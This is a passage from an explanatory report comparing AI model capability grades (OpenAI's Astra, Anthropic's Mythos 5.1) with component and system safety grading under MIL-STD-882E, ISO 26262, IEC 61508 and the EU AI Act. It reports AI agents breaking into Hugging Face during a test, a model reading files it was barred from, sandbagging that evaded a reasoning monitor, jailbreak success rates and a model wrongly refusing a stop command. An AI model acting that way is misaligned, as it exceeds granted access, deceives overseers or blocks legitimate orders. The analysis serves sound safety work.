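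The company's experts then gave Astra source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, and told it to break into a browser and an operating system. The experts could supervise but not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It found a way to get from an ordinary account to full control of the operating system in less than 12 hours.

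Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and successfully attacked browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results are better evidence that Astra meets the "many" part of the threshold than the "hardened" part.

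OpenAI's grade is still reasonable for release decisions. The company treats its test results as a lower limit on the model's ability, because better tools or longer runs could reveal more. Too high a grade makes some customers wait longer or lose access, while too low a grade may let attackers get the model first.

The grade affected OpenAI's internal work as well as the release. The company encrypted saved copies of Astra, monitored all internal work in which the model used tools, and paused any work that did not meet the new rules. It also required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. At release, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop them. OpenAI separately paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident in July.

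OpenAI warns that the monitor in these safeguards may wrongly flag legitimate work as unauthorised behaviour, even when the work has no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but when an integrator's software calls the model directly, the task stops.

Suppose Larch had a monitor like this and it halted the model during a fuel transfer, just before the tank was full. The request to close the inlet valve would never arrive, which is the first kind of unsafe control action in the depot's analysis. The provider would have reduced the risk of a cyberattack but created a new cause of a fuel spill, which only the depot's analysts could notice.

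Astra's card also shows that one model can have several capability grades. Astra's grade is Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement, so a manager who asks for the model's grade would have to say which kind of harm they mean.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 between CB-1 and CB-2

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The evidence for CB-1 came largely from automated tests. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 mark. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. It did poorly on a test of evading DNA suppliers' checks, but Anthropic doubts that this test is a good measure of real ability and plans to drop it.

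Anthropic says plainly in the summary of its card that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but later says that it is difficult to be fully confident and that it is treating the model conservatively, as it did earlier ones. The safeguards are the same under either description.

The CB-2 decision relied more on human judgment. Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4 (4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No specialist gave it a 4. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce experts because it produced few new ideas, judged strategy poorly, and made mistakes that took expertise to catch.

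MCNAIR's independent *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also found that the decision depended mostly on these human-run exercises. This matters because experts can reach very different conclusions, as the chemists did.

One of the exercises produced contrary evidence. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist in two teams and a general microbiologist in the other three. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists had largely closed the gap, but notes that the specialists were better at spotting small technical problems.

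This result weakens the case for a grade below CB-2 but does not overturn it. Only five teams took part, the task was defensive, and a plant disease specialist is not necessarily one of the few world-leading experts that the threshold describes. Anthropic holds its judgement "with some uncertainty".

At CB-1, the company uses real-time filters, controls who can be exempt from them, rewards people who find ways around them, and protects the weights against theft. It also restricted some advanced biology research, even though it had placed the model below CB-2. Its safeguards therefore depend partly on how close the model seems to the next threshold. Under MIL-STD-882E, by contrast, the required work changes only when the index changes.

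### One set of weights, two releases

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with filters that block risky tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It offers Mythos with looser filters to people and organisations it has vetted. So does the CB-1 grade apply to the model or to the way Anthropic releases it?

The tests suggest that capability belongs to the model's weights. Anthropic ran them on Mythos 5.1 and on an earlier version without safeguards, because Fable's filters would have hidden what the model could do. Any ability the testers found in Mythos is also present in Fable.

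The risk also depends on how the model is released. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the card for the previous pair of models, noted that making Fable 5 available to everyone opened new routes to harm. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions but went only to a small number of trusted partners. A reader who knows only which weights each release uses cannot tell which is riskier.

A model's ability can also change while its weights stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model as GPT-5.5 run with a setting that uses more parallel computation. OpenAI usually applies GPT-5.5's results to Pro as well, but tests Pro separately when the setting could affect the risk. Similarly, Astra's attack on the browser might have taken longer or failed without its subagents.

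The clearest solution is to record a model's capability separately from the conditions of its release. A capability grade should describe what the weights can do when testers run them with the best tools and settings that they or a determined attacker could use. A release decision should then describe the safeguards and the permitted users. The functional hazard analysis similarly rates severity without protections and accounts for them later.

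An integrator needs to know the exact release too. Suppose a military laboratory builds a tool for handling infectious samples on Mythos 5.1, then deploys it on Fable 5.1 because more staff can have access to that release. The weights are the same, but Fable's filters may block questions that the staff need to ask, and the laboratory's tests with Mythos would not show this.

### Upstream and downstream safety

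McDermid and colleagues use "upstream safety" to mean assessing a model before anyone knows its application, and "downstream safety" to mean the older practice of assessing a system where people will use it. Their example is a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home, engineers would limit how hard it touches frail residents. In the factory, the most important protection may be a way to disable it before maintenance staff come near.

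One objection to this approach is that capability levels are neither hazards nor failure modes. A syringe pump set to the wrong dose is a hazard. A failure mode is a way a part can fail, such as a valve sticking. When a language model writes a working cyberattack on request, no part has failed, and whether harm follows depends on who has the attack and what they do with it. Likewise, a model that can acquire more computing power might use it to make pictures of cats or look for signs of cancer.

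This objection is correct. An engineer cannot put "Critical in cybersecurity" into a fault tree, because it does not specify which output would be wrong, what would happen next, or the failure rate. McDermid and colleagues point out that downstream engineers may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million operations, while attempts to get around a model's safeguards have succeeded in tens of per cent of tests. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, so 8.5% got through. These prompts were deliberately difficult, so the results do not show how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

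*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that safety cases for the most advanced models depend too much on tests shortly before release. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and tests are only part of the argument for their safety. OpenAI's new controls on training partly address this criticism because they apply long before release.

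McDermid and colleagues want to keep the upstream work. They suggest that the tests could reveal general ways that models fail, which downstream engineers could look for in a particular system. For example, a model may do worse when the world differs from its training data. Engineers working on a self-driving car could ask whether road signs in France and Germany have the same sizes and meanings.

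### Harms that no integrator lists

Capability grading can cover harms that integration grading would miss even if five teams each analysed their own systems perfectly. Nobody at the depot, the ward or the letter office would list "helps a stranger make a weapon" as a function of Larch, because their systems do not do that. If a thief copies the weights and runs them on a private computer, there may be no integrator to do the analysis.

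McDermid and colleagues suggest treating capability levels as "particular risks", a term from aviation for events whose effects spread far beyond one part. Their example is an aircraft engine that bursts and sends fragments through power, hydraulic and fuel lines. They also treat theft of the model's weights as a particular risk.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into attacks. No vehicle, patient or weapon depended on the test, and its intended output was a score. The agents harmed another company, although an engineer who graded the test by its function could have chosen control category 5 and an index of 5, which requires no safety work.

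A careful analyst might have done better by listing what the agents must never do and asking what lay outside the test environment. But a list of permissions would not have been enough, because an agent that breaks into a system uses access that nobody gave it. To see the danger, the analyst would have needed to know that the agents were good at breaking into systems.

The incident therefore supports assessing capability, but it also shows a weakness in how providers had used the results. OpenAI had treated models as High in cybersecurity since February. Based on later tests, it believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. Safeguards that apply only to customers do not protect anyone from a model still in the laboratory, so safeguards need to apply wherever the weights run. OpenAI now requires them for its internal use of Astra.

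Ability was also only part of the cause. OpenAI later placed tempting targets around some of ExploitGym's hardest tasks to see whether models would attack them instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests. Astra never tried, although it is the more capable attacker. A capability threshold measures what a model can do, so a provider also needs evidence of what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm. OpenAI cautions that passing these tests does not prove Astra is reliable elsewhere.

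In a milder case, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its test environment during outside testing and read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. In the same card, it raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cyber evaluations had made it less certain.

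### What a capability grade can decide

A provider can use a capability grade to help decide whether to release a model, who should have access to which abilities, how strongly to protect the weights, and what its own staff may do with the model before release. An integrator cannot use the grade to judge whether the model is fit for a particular safety function, because the thresholds do not concern torque settings, ward alarms or fuel valves.

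A low capability grade does not show that a model is fit for safety-critical use. If Larch's provider reports that the model is below every threshold, the aircraft programme would be wrong to conclude that technicians can rely on it. The report means only that Larch would give little help with a few severe harms, and that might be because it often gets things wrong.

Faults that make a model less useful to a weapon maker can also make it more dangerous for a technician who needs a torque setting. People who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and doses that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors than users who did not. Such weaknesses helped keep the model below CB-2.

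A low grade may also be wrong. Astra's accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told it to do badly. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI had to ask for this behaviour, but concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did the same unprompted.

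The opposite mistake is to treat a high capability grade as a reason to forbid harmless uses. If the letter office replaced Larch with Astra, its staff would still read each draft and send it themselves. The function would still be in category 5 with an index of 5. Banning Astra from the office because it is graded Critical in cybersecurity would remove a useful tool without preventing any mishap on the list.

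The office has one good reason to recheck its analysis. Its index depends on the claim that the model cannot reach anything safety-significant, which is harder to defend in some cases if the model is good at breaking into systems. In an OpenAI test with 22 targets inspired by software in its internal systems, most of them programs that read files, Astra successfully attacked 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol one. If the letter tool can run code on a network that also carries commands to fuel valves, and only software separates the two, the engineer should not assume that the separation will hold. If nothing connects the letter tool to the valves, the index of 5 is much easier to justify.

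## Grading a component in advance for assumed uses

If the five programmes that use Larch each work separately, five teams have to gather evidence about the same weights. Companies that make operating systems, sensors and software libraries faced a similar problem long before language models existed, because they sell one product to customers whose systems they never see. The supplier therefore assumes how a typical customer will use the component, develops it to the grade that such a use would require, and writes down the conditions on which its evidence depends. Each condition is an assumption of use, and the integrator has to check that it holds in the real system.

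### ISO 26262's safety element out of context

ISO 26262 is the international standard on dangerous malfunctions in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the most demanding. Engineers work out the level from how badly a malfunction could hurt someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A company that makes one microcontroller for many cars cannot assess these factors for any of those cars.

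The standard therefore allows a safety element out of context, a component that a supplier develops for assumed requirements instead of a particular vehicle. Renesas, a chip maker, develops most of its safety products this way. The element can be hardware, software or a whole subsystem. It cannot be a complete vehicle function, such as braking, because these elements are not developed for a particular vehicle, as *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* explains.

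ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), the standard's guidance volume, gives examples for a system, a hardware component and a software component. It is not binding, and ISO has marked it for revision. The process has five steps.

1. Set the scope. The supplier states what the element does and where its boundary lies.

2. Assume the surroundings. A vehicle project would normally produce a description of the function, its operating modes, its interfaces, the known hazards and the resulting safety requirements. The supplier has no project, so it has to assume this information, including the ASIL. For example, it might assume that a carmaker will need ASIL D and that the processor will detect faults in its own memory.

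3. Develop the element. From here the supplier follows the ordinary process for hardware or software, with the rigour that the assumed ASIL demands.

4. Hand over the evidence. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists the contents of the package: assumptions about use and environment, safety requirements, safety analyses, validation results and a safety manual. The manual tells the carmaker how to integrate, configure and test the element.

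5. Check the element in the vehicle. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* gives the integrator four tasks. It must confirm that the supplier's assumptions match the target system and that the element's requirements match what the vehicle function needs. It must then verify that the element runs correctly on the target hardware, and run integration tests for that vehicle function.

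If an assumption turns out to be false, the two companies have to analyse the effect. They can change the vehicle or the element, or look for a different element.

An ASIL D rating on such an element is a claim that it meets its stated requirements, with the rigour of ASIL D, as long as the assumptions hold. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, includes the same limit in its definition of safe software, which must meet its safety requirements "under the conditions stated in the safety manual". The carmaker still has to analyse the hazards of its own vehicle and show that the supplier assumed the right requirements, because an ASIL D library does not make a badly designed braking system safe.

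*Safety Element out of Context* (2012) already described difficulties in dividing the safety work among carmakers, their suppliers and chip makers. Šljivo and colleagues complain that the standard specifies which information the integrator needs but gives no method for recording and checking assumptions. They propose contracts, each of which pairs an assumption with a guarantee. A strong contract must hold in every system the supplier has in mind, while a weak one applies only in some of them. They test the approach on a component that moves the lifting arm of a construction machine to a set position, reusing it in two machines. A strong contract for such a component might limit its configuration settings in every machine, while a weak one might guarantee a certain accuracy only for arms of a certain build.

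### Versions from industry, aviation and medicine

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems from which the car standard ISO 26262 was adapted, rates a component's systematic capability from 1 to 4, matching its four safety integrity levels. A systematic fault comes from a mistake in specification, design or manufacture, and all software faults are systematic. A rating of 3 is a claim that the developer guarded against such mistakes as thoroughly as level 3 requires. The claim applies only to a stated function, and only if the integrator follows the component's safety manual. The rating does not cover random hardware failures, such as a chip burning out. The integrator still has to determine the level that each safety function needs, show that the hardware fails rarely enough, and show that the system complies with the manual.

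The US Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 20-148, *Reusable Software Components* (2004), describes how approval evidence for a software component can be reused. Aviation software has levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety, and each level has a list of objectives. For each objective, the developer of a reusable component states whether its evidence earns full, partial or no credit, and what the integrator has to do to complete the rest. The agency reviews the component as part of a real approval project and can then issue a letter accepting the evidence for reuse. Under the letter, objectives with full credit need no repeat work if the component is unchanged and the integrator respects its limits. The letter does not approve the component for installation in another aircraft. The next applicant has to complete the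 remaining objectives, test the component on its own equipment and show that its aircraft does not need a higher level.

Medical device makers often depend on software that nobody designed for medicine. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, calls this "software of unknown provenance", a term that also covers older software with inadequate development records. Such a component has no rating, so it comes with no safety claim. The device's software has a class from A to C, based on the harm it could contribute to. For classes B and C, the manufacturer must specify what it needs the component to do and what hardware and software the component requires. It must also check any published list of the component's known faults for ones that could lead to harm, and treat the component's failure as a possible cause of a hazard.

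Larch would fit this definition if the tool that ranks ward alarms were a medical device, because Larch's provider did not develop it for that purpose. The manufacturer would then have to write down what it needs Larch to do, which would be useful. The fault list would be harder to obtain. A system card describes some of a model's weaknesses, but it does not number faults or record which version corrected each one.

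### Off-the-shelf items under MIL-STD-882E

MIL-STD-882E has no rating for components. The Department of Defense defines software to include commercial and government off-the-shelf products, and items that a programme reuses from elsewhere or receives "as is". The integrator therefore grades all of these as part of the system's software, by the functions they perform, as it would grade new code. A library that had an index of 4 in a training simulator could have an index of 1 in a missile.

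The standard's guidance on software suggests testing and verifying the inputs and outputs of off-the-shelf items. But the more critical indices also call for analysis of design or code, and a commercial vendor may refuse to show either. The programme must then record the missing work as a high risk at index 1, serious at index 2, medium at index 3 and low at index 4. The programme manager either pays for the work or prepares a formal risk assessment for someone with the authority to accept that risk.

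This rule already covers a closed model, whose provider does not disclose its weights or training details. At the fuel depot, Larch's function has an index of 2. If the depot's team cannot analyse Larch's design, it has to record a serious risk, even if the model passes every test.

A supplier's package from another industry can fill part of the gap, but the integrator cannot simply convert its rating. In *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, LaRue and Ruiz (2025) find no direct alignment between the two standards' risk levels, although they argue that ISO 26262's analyses and safety measures can support military projects. An engineer with an ASIL D library should therefore check the package's evidence against each task the index requires.

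### One library in two systems

Suppose a company sells a message-parsing library, which takes a string of bytes from a data link and returns named values, such as "hoist" and "stop". The company assumes its customers will use the library in functions with an index of 1, so it analyses the requirements, architecture, design and code, and tests the library in depth. It also states four assumptions of use.

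Two programmes want to use the library, one that is building the munitions crane's controller and one that is building the unmanned cargo truck's. Both functions have an index of 1.

| Assumption of use | Crane | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| No message is longer than 256 bytes | Holds: the longest has 64 | Holds: the longest has 128 |
| The data link discards corrupted messages | Holds | Holds |
| The calling program ignores the values if the library reports an error | Holds: the crane stops | Holds: the truck brakes |
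| Only one part of the program calls the library at a time | Holds: one loop reads the messages in turn | Fails: braking and steering run at the same time and both call it |

The crane programme accepts the library. Its engineers do not have to repeat the code analysis, but they still have to test the library on the crane's computer and confirm that the crane stops after an error.

The truck programme rejects the library because it would be dangerous in the truck, even though it meets all its requirements. The library keeps a half-read message in a single area of memory. If the braking and steering programs call it at the same moment, one message can overwrite part of the other, and the brakes may receive a steering value. The supplier's tests would never reveal this because they made only one call at a time, as the assumption allows.

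Making one call wait for the other would fix this, but it could delay the brakes too long. If each call takes up to 2 milliseconds, a brake message that waits behind a steering message could take 4 milliseconds, when the brakes might need their values within 3. The team could instead run two copies of the library in separate memory and show that neither can affect the other, or ask the supplier for a version that handles simultaneous calls. An engineer who compared only the two grades would have approved the library, because both were index 1.

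### Where a general-purpose model differs from a library

The library's supplier could state its requirements in full because it knew the message format. A general-purpose model has no complete list of requirements. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequences with an experiment on Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes a driver's speech and has a language model choose a script to control the vehicle. The researchers spoke 30 commands to the system with each of four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5.

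The models' choices agreed with a simple keyword rule in 57% to 70% of cases. The researchers warn against reading these figures as accuracy, since the rule can be wrong too. For "Please speed up", the rule and all four models selected a move to the left lane. For "The front vehicle is weird", the rule and three models selected a move to the right lane, while GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed. Nobody can say which response was wrong, because there is no requirement for how the car should respond to that remark.

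In one clear failure, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help when the driver said "Stop here please". A wrong refusal is usually a nuisance in a chat window, but in a car it means the vehicle never receives the stop command. A supplier that had assumed this use would have required that the model never refuse an order to stop.

Timing was another problem. A supplier's package for a conventional component normally covers timing constraints. In the experiment, the longest delay from speech to action was between 4.5 and 5.2 seconds for three of the models, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 60 metres in 4.5 seconds. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the longest delay was 105 seconds, in which the same car would travel nearly one and a half kilometres. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The test was too small to estimate how often such failures occur. It shows only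 that they are possible, but that is enough to identify what a package would need to cover.

The second difficulty is that the provider did not develop the model to any safety grade. A conventional component's rating mostly describes how carefully it was made. Feakins and colleagues point out that a carmaker could require the developer of a purpose-built machine-learning model to follow good practice from data collection to testing. A provider that trains a model to predict the next word in text from across the web may never have followed such a process. IEC 61508 allows a supplier to assess existing software, but the assessor needs documented requirements and design evidence.

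The integrator cannot easily make up for this. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems, finds that companies building on general-purpose models lack good ways to examine the safety problems they inherit. They also cannot apply some remedies themselves. For example, ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on AI safety in road vehicles, suggests reward modelling as one way to make a system behave as people intend. In reward modelling, a developer trains the model further against a learned score for good behaviour. Feakins and colleagues class this as expensive work that generally falls to the provider.

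The third difficulty is that even a simple product can have too many possible uses for its supplier to analyse. McDermid and colleagues describe a flat electric motor for electric cars, a project on which one of them advised. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, one to the rear axle only, or one to each rear wheel only. The motor is the same in all four layouts, but its failures have different effects. If a motor at one front wheel cuts out, the car may pull to one side, whereas the failure of a single motor on the rear axle affects both rear wheels together. The analysts had to consider every layout, and McDermid and colleagues report that this was more complex than analysing one actual design.

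Four layouts made a motor harder to analyse, so nobody will work through all the uses of a language model. McDermid and colleagues compare the analysis of a safety element out of context to the tests that providers run on their models. The comparison is fair in that both take place before anyone knows the final system. However, the supplier of a safety element tests against the requirements of an assumed use, while a model provider usually tests for general ability or a few severe harms, so passing the provider's tests gives the integrator no list of conditions to check.

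### Supporting a few narrow uses

These difficulties are reasons not to rate a model for every use, but a provider could support only a few chosen uses. It would then offer what Šljivo and colleagues call weak contracts, each valid for one kind of system and one version of the model.

Suppose Larch's provider supports spoken control of a small parts lift in a warehouse. The worst credible mishap is a bruised hand that keeps someone off work for a day, so its severity is marginal. Larch receives the transcript of an order and has to return one of twelve commands or the word "unclear". The provider can now write requirements. An order to stop must always produce "stop", an empty transcript must produce "unclear", and the answer must arrive within a second. The rule for empty transcripts addresses a problem seen in the Talk2Drive experiment, where an order to slow down and move right reached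 Claude Opus 4.5 as an empty string and the model still selected a move to the left lane.

The assumptions of use would fix the model version, the prompt and the language. They would also require ordinary software to reject any answer that is not one of the thirteen permitted and to stop the lift if no valid answer arrives in time.

If an independent switch can stop the lift in time, the function is in control category 2 and its index is 3. The provider would have to analyse the requirements and architecture and carry out in-depth safety testing, which seems possible for thirteen answers. This would not be enough for the munitions crane, because functions that command the crane have an index of 1 or 2. The provider would also have to analyse the design of a model that nobody fully understands. Narrowing the use supplies the missing requirements but does not make the weights easier to inspect.

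The provider is better placed than its customers to do this work. It can examine the weights and training data, correct faults with further training, and spread the cost of one test programme over many customers. But it would have to keep an old version available and accept more responsibility when something goes wrong, perhaps for few sales.

There is also a good engineering objection that a use narrow enough to support may not need a general-purpose model. A small program that recognises twelve commands could be faster and easier to analyse, and Dobbe's preference for simpler models in safety-critical settings applies especially strongly here. The provider's package would be worth having only if people phrased their orders in so many ways that the small program often failed to recognise them. An integrator should ask for a comparison of the two before accepting the package.

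As of October 2026, no large provider appears to have published a package of this kind for a general-purpose model. Recent work focuses on the integrator's side. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) argue that the development of these models can be too complex for established safety methods, which depend on a specific context. They build on the BIG Argument, a safety case structure by Habli and colleagues, to set out what the integrator of a closed model has to consider about the model and its surroundings.

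The later paper on cars goes further and drafts part of a safety argument. It considers one hazard, delayed steering, which can occur because the model does not do what the driver intended or because the model is slow. For the first cause, it calls for evidence from choosing the model, evaluating it and adding guardrails. Several branches of the argument lack adequate evidence. For example, it remains unclear how a safety monitor for the model would work. A provider that supported this use could supply evidence for some of those branches and, as in the aviation scheme, state which ones it was leaving to the carmaker.

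International standards have not settled how to grade AI components in advance. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technologies into three classes according to how far existing safety methods can deal with them. A full classification also includes a rank for how a system uses the technology, so a model cannot be fully classified on its own. A more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was in development in 2025.

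Until the provider of a closed model offers a suitable package, an integrator can follow the medical approach and treat the model as software of unknown provenance. The integrator would write requirements for its own use of the model and assume in the hazard analysis that the model will sometimes fail to meet them.

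## How laws and defence policies divide duties between provider and integrator

An integrator who treats a closed model as software of unknown provenance does most of the safety work alone. The law or policy that covers the system determines whether the provider must help and who is responsible for the result. The European Union's AI Act, for example, grades a model by its capabilities and separately grades each system by its purpose.

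Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems that organisations market or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The legislators considered public international law a better framework for military AI, and they left national security to the member states. The munitions crane is therefore outside the Act, and its engineer can use the Act only as a comparison. However, the exclusion covers systems, not models, so a provider that sells its model to civilian customers in Europe still has duties for the model, even if a defence ministry also uses it.

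### Grading the model by its training

The higher grade for a general-purpose model is "systemic risk". Under the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model gets this grade if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations with fractional numbers.

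A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Suppose Larch has 400 billion weights and its provider trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the law presumes that Larch poses a systemic risk.

The provider chooses both of these numbers before training starts. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Act's recitals (its explanatory notes) state that training takes so much planning that providers should know in advance when they will cross the threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that the models in this group may change over time. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary, for example if better algorithms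 achieve more with less computation.

The presumption can be wrong in both directions. A provider can contest it by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and says in its answers to common questions that the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Autonomy and tool use resemble authority, but they describe the model rather than its role in a particular system.

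All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform integrators, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. *General-Purpose AI Model Governance*, an online summary, lists four more duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain adequate cybersecurity and test the model, including with adversarial tests. These duties apply regardless of how many integrators use the model.

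### Grading the system by its intended purpose

Under Article 6, a system can be "high-risk" in two ways. The first is if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by the product safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, and that an outside body must assess before sale. The second is if its use is one of those listed in Annex III, which span eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and education.

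The legislators chose the Annex III uses because they judged that each one posed a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. When the Commission was preparing the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under this approach.

The intended purpose is the use that the seller of a system specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system is either high-risk or not, so one that could kill many people has the same status as one that could unfairly reject a job applicant. The system's authority over decisions matters in one exception, which exempts a system with an Annex III use from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. The exception never covers systems that profile people.

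The Commission is still settling how to apply these tests. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* says the final version should follow by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, but regulators will start from them, so a company that classifies its system differently should record its reasons.

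### When an integrator takes over someone else's system

The Act uses the word "provider" both for a company that supplies a model and for one that supplies a system. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* points out that these can be different companies, with duties at both levels. An integrator that builds a system on Larch and puts it into service under its own name is the system's provider from the start. It can also become a model provider if it retrains Larch heavily enough. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the test for this.

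Article 25 covers people who begin with another company's finished system. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways in which they become the provider of a high-risk system:

- They put their own name or trademark on a system that is already high-risk.
- They substantially modify a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
- They change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

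Suppose Larch's provider also sells a general chat assistant, and a city council sets it up to rank job applicants. Recruitment is an Annex III use, so the council becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The company that sold the assistant stops being the provider of that system but keeps its duties for the underlying model.

The original company must then help the council. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the company does not have to help if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It can therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in its usage policy, and the council would be fully responsible for a system it cannot inspect.

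An integrator that builds directly on a model has a stronger formal position. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of a model or other part of it to have a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the integrator needs to comply. The opt-out does not apply to this requirement, and the exemption for free and open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. However, Article 25 gives the integrator no remedy if the supplier refuses to sign, so the integrator should negotiate before it designs a system around the model.

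### One model in three civilian uses

Suppose three European organisations build systems on Larch. An office uses it to draft letters. A gas company uses it to read leak reports and close valves in the supply network when people are in danger. A medical software company uses it to rank ward alarms, in a product that an outside body must assess before sale. Each organisation is the provider of its own system.

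| Use | Grade of the system | What Larch's provider owes | What the integrator owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | Not high-risk | The model duties | Transparency, where those rules apply |
| Closing gas valves | High-risk: critical infrastructure in Annex III | The model duties and a written agreement | Risk management, data governance, logs, human oversight and a conformity assessment |
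| Ranking ward alarms | High-risk: medical device law in Annex I | The model duties and a written agreement | The same as for gas valves, with an outside body involved in the assessment |

The hospital that buys the alarm product also has duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works.

Larch poses a systemic risk in all three rows, including the one where it writes letters. If the gas company replaced it with a small model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the law would no longer presume a systemic risk, but the company's duties would be the same and a missed leak would be just as deadly. The amount of computation used to train a model doesn't measure its function or authority in a system.

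High-risk status does not convert into a software criticality index either. The council's recruitment tool is high-risk, but it could have an index of 5 under MIL-STD-882E because it injures nobody. A civilian version of the fuel depot would have an index of 2, but it would probably fall outside Annex III because the utilities listed there are water, gas, heating and electricity, not diesel. It could still be high-risk through product law, but the analyst would need to check each product that Larch helps to protect. A list of uses is quicker to apply than a hazard analysis, but it can omit a dangerous use.

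### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU changed the AI Act's timetable with the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the transparency duties kept their date of 2 August 2026.

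| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I |

The Commission proposed the delay because technical standards and other support for companies were late. As of October 2026, Larch's provider already has duties, while the gas company has until December 2027 and the alarm maker until August 2028. Article 25 has little effect in the meantime because it depends on the high-risk grade. A civilian integrator that wants test access to a model this year has to get it by contract.

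### US rules that grade by use

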